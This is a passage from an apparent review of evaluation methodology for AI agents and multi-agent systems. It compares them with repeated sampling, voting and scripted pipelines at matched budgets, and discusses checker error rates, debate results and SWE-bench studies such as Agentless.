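Suppose the checker in the one-dollar example accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. For single calls, a/s is 0.2/0.28, so the twenty calls now succeed only 71% of the time. For the agent, a/s is 0.6/0.64, and its two runs succeed 82% of the time, which reverses the earlier result. If the checker accepts only 5% of wrong answers, both methods succeed 83% of the time.

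Error rates of this size are realistic. Iyengar tested programs that 17 models had written for HumanEval, using a larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The rate closely tracked the models' ability, perhaps because stronger models make subtler mistakes. The same tests might therefore accept wrong programs from the agent and the single call in the example at different rates, even if both use the same model.

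Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, asked whether enough calls to a weak model could replace one call to a strong model. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval task from each model, kept those that passed the original tests, and checked them with a larger set of tests. The weaker the model, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. Many of the weaker models could not have matched a single GPT-4o call even with an unlimited budget.

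This is compatible with Iyengar's finding that tests catch a larger share of a weak model's mistakes, because a weak model makes so many more of them. If a model is right 20% of the time and 2% of its wrong programs pass the tests, about 7% of its accepted programs are wrong. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the figure is 3%, even if 31% of its wrong programs pass.

A wrong program that passes the tests can also be worse than no program, for example if it puts a bug into working software. To model this, Stroebl and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct program, nothing when no program passed, and a penalty of up to 8 points for a wrong program that passed. Under this scoring, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if the calls were free, and for weak models it could be zero. A system makes a tenth attempt only after nine have failed, and problems like that tend to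 be hard, so a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. A benchmark that gives zero both for a wrong answer and for no answer doesn't measure this harm.

Using the checker more often may not help either. Iyengar studied eight language models that judged answers to MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. At least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong answers. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of just one barely changed the success rate. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and nine verdicts raised the success rate by 1 to 5 points.

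Rejecting correct work does the most harm when there are few attempts. One coding agent solved 32.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with one attempt at each. Its score fell to 25.1% when a language model screened its patches first, because the screening removed correct patches and the agent had no second attempt to replace them. Iyengar found that screening could be worthwhile with several attempts per task.

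Agents such as LDB and Reflexion also stop when a program passes their tests, so they can accept a wrong program too. The risk is higher with repeated calls to a weak solver simply because they produce more wrong answers that the checker could accept.

### Giving both methods the same checker

An agent's scaffold often includes a useful checker, in which case a comparison with repeated sampling is fair only if the sampler can use the checker too. *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (Voboril and Szeider, 2026) makes such a comparison. A constraint model describes a problem, such as scheduling jobs on machines, as variables and rules, and a general-purpose solver then searches for a good solution. The solver can progress much faster with one description of a problem than with another description of the same problem. The agent had to rewrite a given description so that the solver would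 find better solutions within a time limit.

The agent, running on GPT 5.6 Sol, could test each rewrite on three practice instances. A validation program ran the rewrite, checked that its solution also satisfied the original description, and compared the quality of the two descriptions' solutions. The agent repaired or replaced rewrites that failed. Once it had five valid rewrites, it chose the one it considered best.

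Voboril and Szeider tested the chosen rewrites on 150 new instances of 15 problems. Over ten runs per problem, the agent improved an average of 102.8 instances. When the same model wrote five rewrites independently and the same validation program picked the best, 101 instances improved, compared with 110 for ten rewrites and 106 for twenty. The agent's total had a standard deviation of 6.4, so these differences are too small to favour either method. One rewrite from a single call, without validation, improved 64 instances. Using that as the only baseline would have made the agent seem to add almost 40 improved instances.

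The comparison equalizes the number of rewrites but not tokens or dollars. That is reasonable here because the agent needed a median of six attempts to produce its five valid rewrites, so it had at least as many candidates as the five-sample baseline.

The validation program mattered more than the agent's ability to respond to it. In one run, the agent deleted a rule because every optimal solution would satisfy it anyway. But the solver often runs out of time before it finds an optimal solution, and the validation program rejected the rewrite. Independent sampling has the same protection, because it can discard a rejected rewrite and use another.

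Repair helped little because most rewrites were already valid. Voboril and Szeider expect it to matter more on complicated descriptions, where even twenty samples might not include a valid one. On these 15 problems, choosing among the candidates was a bigger obstacle. Choosing whichever of the twenty rewrites turned out best on the test instances would have improved 128 of the 150, 22 more than the validation program's choices did.

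### Where interaction helps

In repeated sampling, each attempt starts from scratch, so the model can't use information from failed attempts. How much this hurts performance depends on how well the model would have used that information.

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared independent answers with chains of answers in which the model is given its earlier output. The independent answers did better on competition mathematics and programming problems. Two of the three explanations Gu and colleagues tested were that independent sampling benefits from a vote or a checker at the end, and that long inputs reduce the model's accuracy. Giving the chains the same vote or checker didn't close the gap. When up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code were added to programming problems, the accuracy of Gemini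 2.5 Flash stayed at about 62%.

The third explanation, a lack of exploration, had the most support. Models that could see an earlier answer reasoned for less time and tended to repeat it. On one math problem whose answer is 735, Qwen3-14B answered 147 in rounds seven and eight, with nearly the same argument. Error messages didn't always help. On one programming problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept failing the same example test and wrote an identical program in rounds five, seven and eight. These experiments date from before September 2025, and newer models may be better at abandoning a failed approach.

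There is some evidence that agents solve more tasks when each run builds on earlier ones than when the runs are independent, provided the feedback is good. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) gave three newer models five attempts at each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Every attempt was an agent run with access to a terminal. The models solved 87.1% of the tasks on average when each run could use the previous run's test results, and 82.0% when the runs were independent. All three models did better with the test results.

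Without test results, the order was reversed. Independent runs, with the model choosing among its five attempts, solved 72.3%. Runs that built on earlier ones solved 69.3%, little more than the 68.2% for a single run, evidently because the model's assessment of its last attempt was a poor substitute for a test.

The 5-point advantage with test results should be treated with some caution because the tests were the benchmark's own grader, which a user with a new task wouldn't have. Also, the two methods had the same number of attempts but not the same number of tokens, because a model had to summarise each attempt for the next one.

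An agent has to interact with its environment when the task description leaves out information it needs. A single model call can't look up a customer's ticket in τ-bench or read a file that isn't in its prompt, and repeating the call doesn't change that. Dong and Shigida therefore limit their conclusion to self-contained problems.

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are an extreme case because they come without instructions, and the player must work out the rules and the goal by acting. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a budget of 2,000 actions. It scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could add notes, skills and tools to the scaffold as it played. The score accounts for how efficiently the agent plays compared with people. Both versions were interactive, so the difference doesn't measure the benefit of interaction over repeated sampling, but it suggests that keeping what one has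 learned can help a lot in such games.

For tasks like these, the useful baseline is several shorter runs of the same agent. *WybeCoder* (2026), a study of agents that write formally verified programs, found a trade-off between allowing more turns in each run and making more independent attempts. The best split depended on the total budget and possibly on the model's training. A developer who reports a gain from longer runs should therefore also report the result of spending the same budget on several shorter ones.

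## Several agents against one at the same budget

Several runs of the same agent become a multi-agent system once they can read each other's output. Papers often compare these systems with a single model call. But five agents that exchange messages for three rounds make 15 calls, and extra calls can raise a score even when the agents don't communicate. When a single model gets a similar budget, it usually does about as well as the multi-agent system on questions where every agent has the same evidence. Results are more mixed on tasks that agents can divide among themselves.

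### How the agents communicate

Many of the "agents" in this research are separate conversations with a language model, each with its own instructions. They have no tools and take no actions.

In a debate, every agent first answers the question alone. It then reads the other agents' answers and can revise its own, usually for a fixed number of rounds. Debates end in either agreement or a majority vote, according to the survey *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025). Some systems give more weight to agents that report more confidence. In one comparison that the survey cites, this weighting worked slightly better than a plain vote, but only after the researchers had calibrated the confidence estimates.

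In a planner-worker system, one call splits the task into parts, other calls work on the parts in sequence or in parallel, and a final call combines the results. In a mixture-of-agents, several models answer the whole question independently, and another model reads all their answers and writes a new one.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi defines a system as communicating if at least one model call reads output from a separate line of work. A majority vote over independent answers is not communication, because a program counts the votes and no model reads another's work. Asking a model to pick the best of ten samples does count under this definition, although it is close to plain repeated sampling.

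### Four categories and six resources

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's framework PACE, from November 2026, sorts comparisons by what the baseline could use.

| Category | Baseline without communication | What else could explain a win over it |
|---|---|---|
| A | One model call | Extra samples or longer reasoning |
| B | Several independent samples, with no check that resources are equal | More tokens, time or money |
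| C | A single agent under the same limit on a named resource | Any resource other than the named one |
| D | A curve of the accuracy that baselines reach at each cost | Any resource that the curve leaves out |

The category letters describe what a comparison controls, not how hard its baseline is to beat. A vote over 40 samples in category B may well be a stronger baseline than a single agent under a tight limit in category C.

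The framework tracks six resources: thinking tokens (the reasoning a model writes before its answer), total tokens, dollars, running time, independent samples, and calls to outside tools or checkers. No experiment can equalise all six. For example, a vote and a debate may use the same number of tokens, but the votes can all run at once, while each round of debate has to wait for the previous one. Researchers should name the resources they will match before they see any results. For each of the others, they should report the measured amount or say that it is unknown.

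The asymmetrical rule for crediting and denying gains then applies to the named resources. If the system wins but the baseline used less, the gain is undetermined. Even a win over a baseline with a large budget shows only that the system is better than that baseline, because another use of the same budget might still beat the system.

### Where a debate's gain comes from

Results from Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, make a good worked example. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi averaged them over 14 pairs of a model and a benchmark. A single run had an accuracy of 0.670, a majority vote over five samples 0.747, and a debate among five agents 0.715. The debate's gain over a single run splits into two parts, calculated here before rounding:

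+0.045 = +0.076 (from five samples and a vote) − 0.031 (from the debate).

A paper that reported only the single run and the debate would make the debate appear to raise accuracy by 4.5 points, when the debate actually lowered it by 3.1 points.

The vote is an especially useful baseline here because it counts the answers that the five debaters gave before they read each other's, so it can't have used more of any resource than the debate did. Its higher average therefore shows that the debate gave no gain on average. In eight of the 14 pairs, the debate failed to beat a baseline that had used fewer resources. In the other six, it beat baselines that had used fewer resources, so those results don't show whether it would still be ahead at the same budget.

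Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model of how agents revise their beliefs. In the model, an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale, which means that its expected value stays the same from one round to the next. A particular debate can move the agents towards the truth or away from it, but these movements cancel out on average, so essentially all of the gain comes from the vote.

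This explains why debating doesn't help, but not why it does worse than voting. It may do worse because agents imitate each other. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question and each is right with probability 0.6. If their answers are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time. Now suppose they keep copying randomly chosen peers until everyone agrees. Each agent is still right 60% of the time, but they all give the same answer, so the majority is also right only 60% of the time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a general version of this result but has not fitted it to Choi and colleagues' data.

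### How many samples a debate is worth

A vote over five samples is a cheap baseline for a debate among five agents, so it can deny a gain but not support one. Supporting a gain in tokens requires more samples. Suppose that K agents debate for T rounds, including the round in which they answer alone, and that the answer makes up a share r of the tokens in one sample, with the prompt making up the rest. The KT calls cost as much as KT samples. In each of the T − 1 later rounds, each of the K agents also reads K − 1 answers from the round before, and reading an answer costs r of a sample. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula for the number of samples that use the same number of tokens is therefore

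k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r.

With five agents, three rounds and r = 0.5, this gives 15 + 20 = 35 samples. A five-sample vote would use only a seventh of the debate's tokens. If the agents reread all the messages from every earlier round, the total rises to 52 or 53 samples.

Two methods that use the same number of tokens can cost different amounts. The 35 samples contain 35 written answers and the debate only 15, because much of the debate's token budget goes on reading. Model providers usually charge more for written tokens than for read ones, so the samples would normally cost more. If the vote over the samples wins at equal tokens, the debate has shown no gain per token, but it could still be better value for money.

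### The audit and a new experiment

The audit described earlier, in which 53 of 123 apparent wins over a single call disappeared when compared with repeated sampling, covers 516 configurations of multi-agent systems. On average, these configurations scored 3.2 points below a single call, 5.1 points below sampled baselines, and 1.2 points below baselines with a matched resource.

That last figure is a reason to be cautious about the collection. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did not choose the nine mostly sceptical studies at random, and one supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. Results for the same method can also differ between studies. One method scored 8.9 points above the baselines in the paper that introduced it, but 2.4 points below the baseline in a later audit. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also calculates that adding two moderately positive studies of typical size would be enough to make the confidence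 interval for the average disadvantage reach zero.

One study in the collection, by Wunderlich and colleagues, has a positive result in category D. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, debate beat a vote over ten samples by 1.3 points, and a mixture-of-agents beat it by 2.7. The costs are only approximately matched, using nearby points on a chart. The audit is good evidence that extra samples explain many reported gains, but it can't show how often communication between agents helps in general.

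Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 250 MMLU-Pro questions.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 40.8% | 1,172 |
| Vote over 16 samples | 58.1% | 13,982 |
| Debate, five agents and three rounds | 56.7% | 19,571 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 50.8% | 13,409 |

The debate scored 16 points higher than one call and 1.5 points lower than the vote (95% confidence interval for debate minus vote, −6.5 to +3.5). The experiment therefore doesn't show whether debate or voting is better, but it makes a large advantage for debate unlikely. The mixture-of-agents did clearly worse than a vote with the same number of tokens.

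Even the 16-point gain is partly an artefact. In 16% of the single calls, the model gave no readable answer, which counted as wrong. This happened in only 4% of the debate calls.

The debaters also showed signs of imitating one another. They all agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. Stopping after the first round and taking a vote would have used 78% fewer tokens than the full debate and lowered accuracy by an estimated 0.8 points, which is well within the noise. Larger models may behave differently, since they might be better at recognising a good argument.

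### Equal thinking tokens

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, April 2026) tested larger models and matched a different resource, thinking tokens. A single agent could use the full token limit in one call, while a team had to share it. The questions came from the FRAMES and MuSiQue benchmarks and required combining several facts. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

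They tested five team designs. In the main one, a planner split the question into steps and workers took them in sequence, each passing its findings to the next. The second gave workers separate subtasks to solve in parallel, and the third assigned roles such as fact extractor and sceptic. The fourth was a debate between two agents, and the fifth was an ensemble in which a judge model chose among independent answers. The table gives the average accuracy over all models and both benchmarks for the single agent and three of the teams.

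| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Sequential workers | Debate | Ensemble with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With a limit of 100 tokens, the models had almost no room to reason, and most teams did better than the single agent. From 500 tokens up, the single agent had the highest average, but its lead was small. At 10,000 tokens, it was less than a point ahead of the debate and the ensemble. The word "outperform" in the title describes the single agent's lead over the sequential workers better than its lead over the other teams.

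The single agent often stopped well short of its token limit. On MuSiQue with a limit of 1,000 tokens, a sequential team of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents wrote about twice as much visible reasoning as a single agent did. The single agent's ties and wins are more convincing because it achieved them with less visible reasoning.

The teams' wins are hard to trust for the same reason. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate beat the single agent by 3 to 5 points at every limit from 500 tokens up. This result deserves some attention because it pairs the strongest of the four models with the harder benchmark. But part of the lead may come from extra thinking. Tran and Kiela also tried a single agent told to compare interpretations of the question before answering. It matched debate at 2,000 tokens and trailed by 1 to 3 points at the other limits. They caution that the thinking-token counts from Gemini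 are only approximate.

### What the information argument proves

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that the single agent can see, and M the messages that a team produces from C. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, states that

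I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

Processing C into messages M can lose information about the answer but can't add any. If the last agent in a team answers from M alone, an agent with C could write the same messages itself and then follow the last agent's procedure, so it could be right at least as often. The lowest possible error rate with C is therefore no higher than with M.

The argument applies only to the best possible use of C, which language models don't achieve. A mathematics problem contains all the information needed to solve it. Thinking for longer and sampling again add none, yet both make models more accurate. Debate could help in the same way. If the agents can still see the original question, they also lose no information by exchanging messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar theorem for agents with identical evidence and points out that it doesn't settle whether debate or voting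 is more accurate when both use the same number of tokens. Answering that question requires experiments.

Tran and Kiela address one way models fall short of the ideal, their poor use of long or noisy text. If a single agent in effect works from a damaged version of C, called C̃, the theorem guarantees that I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; C̃), but not that I(Y; C̃) ≥ I(Y; M), because the team's messages come from C, not C̃. A team that splits up and filters the text could therefore have more usable information than the single agent.

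They tested this with Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue by damaging the input. The single agent was ahead of the sequential workers when random tokens replaced 30% of the text, but the workers were clearly better at 70%. Masking tokens with a blank symbol had a similar effect. When the researchers instead deleted 70% of the tokens, the single agent kept a small lead. It also led throughout when they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the least artificial kind of damage. The workers therefore did better only under severe corruption, and the experiment covered just one model and one token limit.

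### Tasks that a team can divide

The best case for multi-agent systems comes from tasks with tools, where agents can look for different things at the same time. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. Its expanded version covers 260 configurations, each combining a benchmark, a design and one of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

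Agents in the independent team never exchange messages, and their outputs are simply joined at the end. The centralised team has a coordinator that assigns work to three agents and reviews it. The decentralised team debates, and the hybrid team has a coordinator but also allows some direct messages between workers. The table compares the single agent with the centralised team, averaged over models.

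| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial research | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

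Kim and colleagues report changes relative to the single agent's score, so the rise from 34.9% to 63.1% on Finance Agent appears as +80.8%. The worst result was −70% on PlanCraft, where the single agent scored 56.8% and the independent team scored 17.0%. The average change over all benchmarks and team designs was −0.3%.

The agents' records suggest that the two extremes differ because a question about a merger divides naturally into separate jobs, while crafting an item in Minecraft does not. For the merger, one agent can read the company's filings while another follows the news and a third studies the effect on operations. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and crafted a wall in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see.

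Even on the financial questions, communication was probably not the main source of the gain. The independent team, whose workers exchanged no messages, scored 57% higher than the single agent. That is a gain of about 20 points, compared with 28 for the centralised team. Dividing the work or doing more of it could account for those 20 points.

It is also doubtful that the budgets were equal. Kim and colleagues say they matched total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial. But their settings allow the single agent at most 10 iterations and a team of three workers up to 45 (three per worker in each of five rounds). The single agent took 7.2 turns on average and the centralised team took 27.7. Elsewhere in the paper, Kim and colleagues report that the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent.

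If the single agent did have the smaller budget, we can't tell whether the teams' gain on Finance Agent would hold at an equal budget until someone gives the single agent as many turns or combines several of its independent runs. The teams' loss on PlanCraft is more certain, because they did much worse despite taking more turns.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues conclude from their results that, in general, adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. This is plausible because a more capable agent leaves fewer mistakes for a team to correct while the coordination overhead stays the same, but the evidence for the 45% threshold is weak.

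The threshold comes from a regression that predicts accuracy from properties of the model, the task and the team. One term measures how the effect of adding agents changes as the single agent's accuracy rises. Dividing the general effect of adding agents, 0.040, by the size of that term, 0.236, gives the point at which the benefit reaches zero. But the 0.040 is indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.074 to 0.155), so the threshold could lie well above or below 45%.

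The other term is also uncertain. It is statistically significant (p = 0.004) if all 260 configurations are treated as independent observations, but they come from only six benchmarks, and the p-value rises to 0.105 when Kim and colleagues account for this. They still describe the saturation effect as their most robust finding because the single agent's accuracy remains a significant predictor. But that predictor's coefficient is positive, which means that tasks that are easier for one agent are also easier for a team. This does not show that teams help less on easy tasks.

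Some of the benchmark averages also break the rule. Debate raised accuracy on Workbench from 62.9% to 66.4%, although the single agent was well above the threshold. On Terminal-Bench, the single agent was below it, but the centralised team scored even lower. Kim and colleagues report that the threshold gave the right prediction for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But they used only 20 tasks from each benchmark, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 points on a typical score.

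The full regression accounts for only a modest share of the variation in accuracy, with an R² of 0.373 on held-out configurations. A much simpler version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the coordination measures add very little.

Kim and colleagues also report that the regression correctly predicts the best design for 87% of held-out configurations. It did worse on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, wrongly predicting for all three that the hybrid team would do best on BrowseComp-Plus. The same test provides some of the better evidence for teams. The best team raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34% to 48%, though GPT-5.2 improved by only 3 points. The single agent probably had fewer turns here too.

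### When messages can add something

Messages can supply new information only if the agents have different evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a puzzle in which five agents chose among four candidates. All five saw the same four criteria, which favoured the wrong candidate. Six more criteria favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of them. A vote over the agents' separate answers was correct 7.7% of the time. Debate raised accuracy to 18.2%. A vote over 30 separate answers used almost as many tokens as a debate but was correct only 1.0% of the time.

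Debate therefore easily beat voting at a similar budget, but it was still useless. One call that received all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens, compared with the debate's 23,604. The debating agents mentioned all of their private criteria between them in only 6% of the puzzles. A sham debate, in which the agents read messages about other puzzles, used more tokens but scored 24.8%, about the same as guessing (25%).

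The failure isn't limited to one small model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites an experiment by Li and colleagues with 15 models, in which groups with the evidence divided among their agents were right 30.1% of the time, while a single agent with all the evidence was right 80.7% of the time. When one agent can hold all the evidence, the baseline for a group should be a single agent that has all of it.

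External checks can help even when all agents have the same evidence. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent corrects itself with probability 0.3, and a right agent switches to a wrong answer with probability 0.1. Accuracy drifts towards 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75%, so agents that start at 60% improve and agents that start at 85% get worse. This is one way a threshold like Kim and colleagues' could arise. If a checker accepts every correction but blocks 90% of the switches to a wrong answer, accuracy drifts towards 0.3/(0.3 + 0.01), or about 97%, instead. A fair comparison has to give repeated sampling the same checker.

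A coordinator that reviews its workers' output is a weaker safeguard than an external check, because it is a language model too. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors grow 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. These estimates come from analysing tokens in the agents' records, not from counting failed tasks. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks, centralised teams 53.7% and single agents 53.4%. The coordinator seems to have prevented most of the harm of using a team, without making the team better than one agent.

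Teams can also gain from combining models that make different mistakes. If the answers of K agents have a pairwise correlation of ρ, their average has the same variance as the average of K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent answers. Averaging five agents with a correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces variance only as much as averaging about 1.7 independent ones, so lowering the correlation could help a lot.

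In practice, mixing models has brought only small gains. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi mixed Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen 2.5 7B, the correlation fell by 0.175, but the majority vote improved by 0.3 points, well within the noise. Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on BrowseComp-Plus. Mixed debating teams scored 2.0 points higher on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, while mixed centralised teams scored 12.6 points lower. A weak model can make different mistakes and still lower the average by making more of them. Voting requires no messages between models, so a mixed team's win over a single model does not show that its members gain anything by talking.

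## Fixed scripts and minimal agents in software engineering

A single model call is a poor baseline for repairing a large software project, where the model has to find the faulty code before it can fix it. Two better baselines are a scripted pipeline and a minimal agent, which gives the model a command line and very little else. Most of the evidence about both comes from SWE-bench and its subsets.

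### What a SWE-bench task contains

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *SWE-bench* from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. They kept the 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it.

The system being tested receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. One issue, for example, is that the web framework Django accepts usernames that end in a line break. The average issue is 195 words long, and the average project has 438,000 lines of code in about 3,000 files. The average reference fix changes only 33 lines in one or two of those files.

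The system submits a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove. The grader applies the patch and runs tests that the system has not seen. Some tests check that the issue is fixed, and others (a median of 51 per task) check that existing features still work. A task counts as solved only if all the tests pass. Many results use one of two subsets, either SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks that are more self-contained, or SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks that human reviewers screened.

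### Keyword retrieval and the Devin report

In Jimenez and colleagues' own baseline, a standard keyword search called BM25 ranks the project's files by similarity to the issue, and a program pastes as many as will fit into a prompt. The model then writes a patch in one call. It can't open another file, run code or correct a mistake.

Claude 2, the best model in the original test, solved 1.96% of the tasks this way. The baseline had obvious weaknesses. The search had room for 27,000 tokens of code but missed every file that needed changing in almost half the tasks. Formatting or other errors prevented the grader from applying 57% of Claude 2's patches. When the researchers supplied exactly the files that the reference fix edits, Claude 2 solved 4.80% of the tasks.

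Those were the scores to beat in March 2024, when Cognition announced Devin, an agent for software development. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) gives Devin's score as 13.86%, "far exceeding the previous highest unassisted baseline of 1.96%". Both that figure and the 4.80% that Cognition quotes for a model given the right files match Jimenez and colleagues' results. Cognition's launch post, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, states that all the other models were told which files to edit, but the 1.96% comes from a model given files found by keyword search.

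Devin solved 79 of 570 randomly chosen tasks, so its score has a margin of error of about 3 points, and the sevenfold gain is much too large to be chance. The cause of the gain is less clear. Devin could search the project, run tests and work for up to 45 minutes, but it also ran on models that Cognition did not name. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released the same month, solved 3.79% with the same keyword search, so a newer model alone could nearly double the baseline. Claude 3 Opus solved 9.39% when Jimenez and colleagues gave it the right files and hid all the code except the lines around the correct edit. Devin had no such help, so this isn't a fair baseline for it. But the higher score shows how much of the difficulty lay in finding the code to change, which a better search program might also have found.

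Cognition acknowledged that neither baseline is strictly comparable with an agent. It also ran Devin on 100 tasks with the final tests visible, and the success rate rose to 23%. Cognition rightly kept this result separate from the main one, since the tests gave Devin a near-perfect way to check its work.

Comparing agents with retrieval is more informative when both use the same model. On SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks with keyword retrieval and 18.0% in SWE-agent. Agents were therefore a large improvement over the retrieval baseline, but it remained unclear whether the model needed the freedom to choose its own actions or only a better sequence of steps.

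### Agentless, step by step

In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested this with a three-phase pipeline of localisation, repair and patch validation, in which the model never decides what to do next.

Localisation narrows the search in stages. The program first gives the model the issue and an outline of the project's folders and file names, and the model lists the files most likely to need changes. The model also rules out irrelevant folders, and a separate search compares the issue with chunks of the remaining code by meaning to produce a second list. The program combines the two lists and keeps three files. It then shows the model a skeleton of each file, little more than the headers of its classes and functions, and the model picks the relevant classes and functions. Finally, the model reads their full code and names the places to edit. The program runs this last step four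 times, producing four sets of locations.

In the repair phase, the model sees each set of locations with ten lines of code on either side and writes ten patches for each set, 40 in all. Each patch gives a piece of existing code and its replacement, which is cheaper than rewriting the file and leaves less room for error.

In the validation step, the program has to choose one of the 40 patches without the hidden tests. It runs the project's existing tests and keeps the patches that break the fewest, ignoring any test whose result the model expects a correct fix to change. The model also writes up to 40 candidate tests meant to reproduce the issue. The program discards those that don't fail on the original code and takes the most common of the rest. It then chooses among the patches that pass this test by majority vote, ignoring differences in spacing and comments.

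The reproduction tests were a poor check on patches. Agentless produced one for 213 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, but only 94 of these tests passed with the reference fix applied. If no patch passes the reproduction test, the program falls back on the existing tests and the vote, which limits the effect of faulty tests.

The table compares Agentless with some other systems of the time on SWE-bench Lite. The other systems' scores come from their developers or the official leaderboard.

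| System | Model | Solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword retrieval, one call | GPT-4 | 2.7% | $0.13 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4o | 18.3% | $2.53 |
| Moatless | GPT-4o | 24.7% | $0.14 |
| AutoCodeRover-v2 | GPT-4o | 30.7% | Not reported |
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 32.0% | $0.70 |
| MentatBot | GPT-4o | 38.0% | Not reported |

Agentless beat SWE-agent by almost 14 points with the same model, at little more than a quarter of the cost. It generates 40 patches, so it is partly a form of repeated sampling, but it still spent less than SWE-agent, which makes the comparison fair to SWE-agent on cost. Agentless also had the highest score of any open-source system, though it solved only four more tasks than AutoCodeRover-v2, and the agent Moatless was much cheaper.

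Eight closed-source systems scored higher, up to 43%. Most of their developers did not name the model they used, but MentatBot used GPT-4o and scored 6 points higher than Agentless. Another of the eight, Isoform, was built on an earlier version of Agentless. The result still shows that most published agents had not yet justified their extra complexity, which comparisons with the retrieval baseline had hidden, but it doesn't show that a script was as good as any agent.

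### Whether agents overtook the pipelines

The Agentless script was a standard tool for a while, and OpenAI used it to report the performance of GPT-4o and its o1 models on SWE-bench Verified. Xia and colleagues had blamed the agents' poor results on misused tools, bad decisions and an inability to recover from a wrong step. These were weaknesses of 2024 models, so there was reason to expect better models to help agents more than scripts.

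Pipelines improved too. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to repair software and ran it in a simplified version of Agentless. It solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, but it wrote 500 patches for every task and chose one using up to 30 reproduction tests. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same month, February 2025, and it later scored 52.8% in a minimal agent. The best score for a minimal agent has since reached 97.0%. These scores are 12 and 56 points higher than the pipeline's, but part of each gap comes from the difference between the models, which probably explains most of the 56 points.

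By September 2025, agents were so dominant that *Lita* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) left pipelines out of its SWE-bench experiments, on the grounds that agents had already matched them. It did include one pipeline, Aider, on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Aider has the model write an edit, runs the tests, and gives the model one more try if they fail, whereas the agents had up to 50 turns.

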